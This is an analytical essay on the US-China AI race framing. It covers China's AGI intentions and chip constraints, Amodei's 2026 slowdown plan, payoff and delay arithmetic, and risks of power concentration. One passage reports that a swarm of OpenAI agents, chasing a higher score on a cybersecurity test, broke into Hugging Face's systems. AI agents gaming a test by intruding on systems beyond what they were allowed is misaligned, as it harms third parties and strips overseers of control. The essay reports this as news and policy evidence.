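Transformer's history is based largely on a paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors about how the technology industry has used the idea of a race. Some of the history's best evidence on motive concerns OpenAI. When Altman asked US intelligence officials for billions of dollars in 2017, he warned them of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Eight years after Altman's warning, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of major Chinese investment in any such project.

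OpenAI's March 2025 comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mention China more than 30 times and bring it into every policy proposal. The company cited the need to beat China as a reason to build data centers faster, use more AI in government, and loosen copyright restrictions on training data. The copyright argument is plausible, since American companies could fall behind if their rivals alone were free to train on everything, but OpenAI would want the same change even without Chinese competition.

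Others cited the race to argue against regulation. In 2024 California legislators considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required AI companies to test their powerful models for safety before release. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Mark Zuckerberg had made a similar argument before ChatGPT existed, telling the Senate in 2018 that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would put American companies behind Chinese ones.

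None of this shows that the warnings are false. American arms makers profited from fear of Soviet missiles, and the Soviet Union did have missiles, though not the lead over the United States that was alleged in 1960 as the "missile gap". Industry also explains only part of the framing, which *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) traces largely to government actors and policy commentators who see AI's military uses as key to national security. The two sides also share some funding. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funded RAND and CSET, a Georgetown University research center, both of which Transformer names among the apparent influences on Biden's China policy.

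People also use the same race to justify opposite policies. Nvidia, which sells AI chips, calls export controls "misguided" and argues that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". David Sacks, as President Trump's AI adviser, said it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to make its own. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese models and doesn't sell chips, wants tighter controls. Each company favors the policy that suits its business, so we can't tell from their motives which is right.

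Sacks and Anthropic disagree partly about what winning means. Sacks defines it as "the world runs on the American technology stack", which is a matter of market share, while Anthropic defines it as having the most powerful AI. A country could do very well at one and badly at the other.

### What China says, spends and builds

China's most comprehensive plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Its purpose is to spread AI across the economy, partly to cope with the country's demographic problems. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, says that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", which Transformer interprets as cautious wording that doesn't commit the government to a particular approach. The Chinese term for AGI is also closer in meaning to "general-purpose AI".

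Beijing's public plans are limited evidence, because a government with a secret program would leave it out of them. The stronger evidence is that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralize the country's computing power, a step Transformer calls necessary for a serious state-led attempt at AGI.

Some evidence suggests that China is racing to build AGI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build it. China's 2017 plan referred to building "China's first-mover advantage". In *AGI*, a set of slides on racing and cooperation, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) placed that phrase beside Putin's remark about ruling the world. Rendall and colleagues, who doubt that China is racing, also cite an NBC News report of October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. But people in China who talk about AGI don't all mean the same project. Zhu Songchun,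 who runs a Beijing institute devoted to AGI, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, both think it will need a body to act in the physical world, which is a different approach from training ever-larger language models.

Transformer contrasts the roughly $2 billion Zhipu has raised with the $13 billion Microsoft alone has put into OpenAI. This is not the fairest comparison, because Zhipu is a start-up, and China also has Alibaba, a giant that can pay for AI out of its other businesses. Still, American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers, and nobody has pointed to Chinese spending on that scale.

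Chinese companies also have fewer advanced chips and less capital than American ones, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer. But their models are much closer to American ones than this suggests. DeepSeek needed only four months to release a rival to o1, and Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that the American lead was a matter of months.

### A lack of intent or a lack of chips

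If China badly wanted AGI but couldn't get the chips, it would behave much as it would if it preferred useful applications. Ng says that because of chip shortages, it would make no sense for Chinese companies to bet everything on computing power. This explanation supports the critics' description of China, but it also suggests that export controls are one reason that description is accurate.

In a debate that IT Brief New Zealand reported, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund quoted DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that "money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the bans on advanced chips. His company, at least, would apparently build more if it could get the chips.

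If the Chinese government were determined to reach AGI, it would probably concentrate its scarce chips in one or two projects, and it has not done so. Most likely, a shortage of chips is holding back Chinese companies, while the state has not made AGI a priority. The state's priorities could change much faster than a chip industry can grow, so this evidence doesn't refute Aschenbrenner's advice to plan for the worst case. But it makes it important to know what would lead Beijing to prioritize AGI, and American policy is one of the few influences on that decision that Americans control.

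The US government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either. Trump announced in September 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but his administration has repeatedly loosened the chip controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that Washington does not fully act on its rhetoric.

### What race talk does to cooperation

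In February 2025 Chinese AI scientists and policy experts, with government support, launched a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes and proposed international cooperation to prevent "substantial AI risks". That summer, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang announced a plan calling for global technical standards. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke see these steps as evidence of a strong appetite in China for cooperation, including with the United States. A skeptic could answer that a country that is behind has good reason to favor rules that slow the leader.

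The White House published its AI Action Plan at about the time of the Shanghai conference. The plan opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, heard a Chinese participant in Shanghai say that this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one remark, but it matches the critics' prediction that American talk of dominance weakens Chinese advocates of caution.

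American policy has also closed off some contacts. The international network of AI safety institutes does not include Chinese institutions, and the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, which restricts what American companies may export to it. When Senator Bernie Sanders called for more international cooperation at a panel with two Chinese scientists in the spring of 2026, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country but the United States "set the global standard". Soon afterwards, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the United States and China were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent in charge.

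In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues argued that joint research on AI safety might succeed even if every attempt at arms control failed, because whoever deployed superintelligence first would be more likely to know how to align it. Aschenbrenner's objection to treaties is weaker when applied to joint safety research, because a country that learns how to control its own AI loses little if its rival learns the same, provided the research does not also make the rival's AI more capable.

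## Whether a democratic lead would make AI safer and keep power in check

Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's plans for using a lead all depend on the winner being able to control the AI it builds. The MIT physicist Max Tegmark argued in October 2024 that it probably couldn't. In *The Hopium Wars*, a reply to Amodei's entente strategy, he calls the contest a "suicide race", which both sides lose if either one finishes, unlike an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser. His reason is that people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He also thinks that if the West scales up quickly, China will almost certainly do the same, and both will cut corners.

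Tegmark would have both countries build "tool AI" instead, meaning controllable AI that helps with particular goals. Each government would set safety standards out of self-interest, as it does for drugs and aircraft, and a company would have to show quantitatively that its AGI was safe before releasing it. The plan could start without a treaty, but only if governments shared Tegmark's estimate of the danger. A government that expects AGI to win wars and thinks it can probably control the technology has a reason to exempt its own military project from those standards.

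A commenter on the post asked whether losing control of AI is a greater danger than permanent authoritarian rule. The commenter put Amodei's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5–25%, and guessed that Amodei would put the chance of permanent authoritarianism at 50–75% if nobody acted to prevent it. Someone with estimates like these could take Tegmark's warning seriously and still want to race.

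### Why racing might defeat itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the premises of the case for racing, which are that superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and put their own survival first. They conclude from these premises that a race would risk war, loss of control, and the end of democracy in the winning country.

War is a risk because a country about to lose its nuclear deterrent has reason to attack the leading country's data centers and chip factories first. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this. The trailing country might not understand what is at stake, but then there is no need to race it. The leader's project might stay secret, which is unlikely given its size. Or the trailing country might expect to win, but then the race is so close that nobody has time to spare for safety. This is a problem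 for Aschenbrenner, because the long, visible lead he wants for safety is also the kind most likely to provoke an attack. Bauschard writes that to China such a lead could look like "a closing window", and Rendall and colleagues think a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

The argument about control is similar. Superintelligence gives a decisive advantage only if AI improves very suddenly, since otherwise rivals would keep up. But sudden improvement also leaves the least time to work out how to control the AI.

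Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the situation as a "trust dilemma", in which each country would rather hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is greater than one in nine.

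This result depends heavily on the low value of winning alone. A government that valued winning alone at 12 instead of 2 would do better to race whatever its rival did. Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which fear is enough to make the United States build superintelligence. In it, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. Katzke and Futerman propose inspection, which could lower the 20% figure.

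### Amodei's plan to spend the lead

Aschenbrenner and Amodei had answered the worry about control by saying that a lead would allow time to solve the problem. In a September 2026 essay, Amodei proposed using some of that time by slowing AI development. In January he had called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would keep going. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, presents the new essay as a reversal.

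Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. The incident is better evidence for Tegmark's position than for the value of a lead, because OpenAI was one of the leading companies and still lost control of its agents.

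His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier AI company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
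3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Until the third step succeeds, China limits how far the second can go. Under the rule as Bauschard reports it, democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the CCP. Amodei wants to widen that lead by denying China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment and cracking down on smuggling and remote use of data centers abroad.

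China's commerce ministry took Amodei's essay as more evidence that Washington wants "technological hegemony", according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wants China's cooperation while trying to slow China down. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, makes a similar complaint from the American side. The objection has some force, because measures that make the second step feasible may well make the third harder.

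### What a six-month delay costs

Suppose American companies stop improving their models for six months. (Working at half speed for a year would put them equally far behind schedule.) What remains of the lead depends on how their followers make progress:

| Lead before the delay | Followers do their own research | Followers only copy, and the leader's best models are on sale | Followers only copy, and the leader keeps its newer models private |
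|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 18 months | 18 months | 24 months |
| 6 months | None | None | 6 months |
| 2 months | Followers 4 months ahead | None | 2 months |

With a 24-month lead, the leader stays ahead in every case despite the delay. With a two-month lead, the delay lets a follower that does its own research overtake the leader, but a follower that relies on distillation can only catch up, because it then has no better model to copy. The last column assumes that none of the models that make up the lead are for sale, so the follower has nothing new to copy.

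*America First*, an essay on Substack, speculates that American companies could slow down together and still keep their lead, because slower American progress would probably slow open models elsewhere. Chinese companies do their own research as well as copying, so an American slowdown would probably slow them only partly. In July 2026 Anthropic argued for tighter export controls because, it said, Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorized distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). But if distillation matters that much, American companies would also lose less of their lead by slowing down than people fear, provided that they keep their newest models private.

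Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before AI becomes critically powerful. In May, Anthropic had claimed an American lead of only "at least several months". By his own rule, American companies probably could not slow down that much on their own. Most of the extra time would have to come from a wider lead or an agreement with China.

The table also uses a single number for the lead, and Bauschard asks what the lead is in. The United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while China has AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. AI-driven drones also need minerals, factories and trained people, which a better model doesn't supply. A delay in training might therefore set the United States back only a little in drones but much more in cyberattacks, which depend more on the model. Anyone who applies Amodei's rule has to decide which of these leads counts.

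### What companies and governments did next

*‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all publicly agreed with Amodei on the day the essay appeared. Two days earlier, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had spoken out against slowing down. Altman was already moving towards Amodei's position. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) quotes him as saying after the Hugging Face break-in that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". In 2024 he had said only two futures were possible, and neither involved deliberately going slower.

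President Trump responded that week with his posts about winning AI. In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) sided with Trump. By the arithmetic above, Leavy's charge holds only if the delay is longer than the lead, at least if the aim is only to stay in front. Someone who wants the longest possible lead will see any delay as a loss.

Karpf objects that Amodei asks the public to trust the industry to police itself. Amodei compares his embedded evaluators with the supervisors who sit inside banks, but banks let supervisors in because the law requires it. Karpf argues that evaluators on ordinary salaries would soon want jobs at Anthropic, and that evaluators on Anthropic-sized salaries would depend on the company's backers. He compares the arrangement with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before it collapsed.

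Karpf somewhat overstates his case, because Amodei does call on governments to require other companies to admit evaluators. But Karpf is right that a company can withdraw a voluntary commitment when it becomes expensive. Steven Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, made a related point to Fortune (2026) shortly before the essay appeared. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", not one-off decisions by individual companies.

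Amodei announced another one-off decision on 30 November 2026, in the sequel to his essay. Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, while continuing smaller-scale research. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

In June the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa had said he did not believe Anthropic's earlier call for a global brake was genuine (Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). The delay is some evidence against his view, because Anthropic lost time while its competitors were free to continue.

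The training delay does not seem to have given anyone else much extra time. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, less than a tenth of six weeks. If the estimate is about right, the delay neither helped China much nor made AI much safer. The group had argued in *How to pace the US frontier* that it might be good to begin with domestic regulation, which would bind every American company at once.

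In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that the regulations legislators have considered would barely reduce the lead. He looks at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law, which would, among other things, make the largest companies publish their rules for what their models may and may not do. If complying with such laws took up 1% of a company's effort, which seems high for paperwork, a year's progress would take less than four extra days. That delay wouldn't threaten the lead, but it is also far shorter than the year or two that Amodei wants.

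### Who would check the side in front

Even a superintelligence that obeyed its owners perfectly could threaten democracy. Katzke and Futerman argue that if it gave the United States a decisive advantage over other countries, it would give the few people in charge of it the same advantage over everyone else in the United States, making a coup much easier. A race makes this risk worse because the people running the project would have to work fast and in secret, with little time for public oversight. Katzke and Futerman suggest that AI might have to refuse illegal orders, as soldiers should.

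Amodei accepts much of this. In his January 2026 essay, "The Adolescence of Technology", he lists who might use AI to seize power. He puts the CCP first and democracies with advanced AI second, ahead of AI companies and other undemocratic countries with large data centers. He compares democracies armed with AI to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it. In a democracy, as in an autocracy, AI would leave few people in a position to refuse an order.

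Amodei wants democracies to use AI for defense in every way that would not make them more like their autocratic enemies. He rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda against a country's own people. He finds fully autonomous weapons a harder case. They have legitimate uses (he mentions Ukraine and Taiwan), but he fears a drone army that a handful of people could command. He suggests that branches of government other than the executive might help oversee such weapons.

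Amodei also thinks existing law has gaps. The US government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the Constitution, and AI could use the recordings to work out who is loyal. He would support new civil liberties laws, or even a constitutional amendment. He writes that ordinary corporate governance is unlikely to be enough to keep companies in check, and that they might publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware or use their products for propaganda. These limits are sensible, but most of them depend on laws that nobody had passed or on companies keeping their promises.

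The Pentagon tested some of them within weeks, when it wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose and Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might give a foreign enemy access. Anthropic went to court, and OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon.

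Anthropic's refusal acted as a check on the government here, but one company's refusal is a weak check if the government can punish the company and buy from a competitor. It is also a strange check for a democracy to rely on, since Anthropic is unelected. Aschenbrenner's plan for a single national project would remove even this check, because no separate company would be left to refuse.

In June 2026 the government showed that it could also stop a company, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They stayed off the market for about twenty days. According to Parekh, the government then restricted OpenAI's best models too. This weakens the fear that AI companies are beyond anyone's control, but it doesn't show that the officials who gave the order face any comparable restraint.

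Voters might restrain them, but most of the people a decisive American lead would affect cannot vote in American elections. One of them is Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek. He wrote in September 2026 that frontier AI should be open and cheap for everyone, and that he didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it (Zhang 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). Liu works for a competitor, but his worry is much like Altman's 2024 worry that authoritarian governments would keep AI's benefits to themselves.

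### Money from the Gulf

Aschenbrenner warned in 2024 against letting dictatorships fund and house the computers that would run AGI. He wanted America to control this infrastructure, "not some dictator in the Middle East". A government could seize a data center on its soil or steal the model weights.

In May 2025 OpenAI announced a very large data center in Abu Dhabi as part of a program to spread democratic AI. The United Arab Emirates is a federation of hereditary monarchies. The best defense of the deal is that the Emirates would otherwise build with Chinese technology, and that American companies can set conditions as suppliers. That may be true, but it is an argument for keeping an ally away from China and has little to do with democracy.

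Amodei opposed building big AI data centers in the Gulf, but in a memo to staff that leaked in July 2025, he said that Anthropic would seek investment there, although this would probably enrich dictators. He wrote that "no bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. Taking Gulf investment does differ from building data centers there, since a shareholder without a vote can't seize a data center. Still, a company that expects to need more money has a reason to keep its investors happy. Both companies made these compromises because leading in AI is so expensive, and a faster race would make it more expensive.

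### Repression at home and danger abroad

Nathan Robinson, the editor of *Current Affairs*, questions the reason for wanting a democratic lead. Amodei's evidence against the CCP is largely that it represses its own people, and he concedes that they are most likely to suffer from Chinese AI. Robinson replies that this repression doesn't make China a threat to anyone else, because a government can be brutal at home and cautious abroad, and democracies have started many wars.

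Robinson is right that the inference fails as it stands, but defenders of the framing have other arguments. Amodei's main argument is that a country with far better AI than everyone else could defeat any army, so its neighbors would depend entirely on its goodwill. He also points out that China already exports surveillance technology to other autocracies, which could use AI to make their own rule permanent without a war.

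The argument about ability applies to every country, including the United States. It favors an American lead only if American institutions would restrain whoever held that lead, and the events of 2026 give mixed support for that. The argument about surveillance exports is more specific to China and doesn't depend on any assumption about conquest. But it supports narrower measures than military superiority, such as controls on surveillance technology and the international taboo on AI-enabled repression that Amodei proposes.
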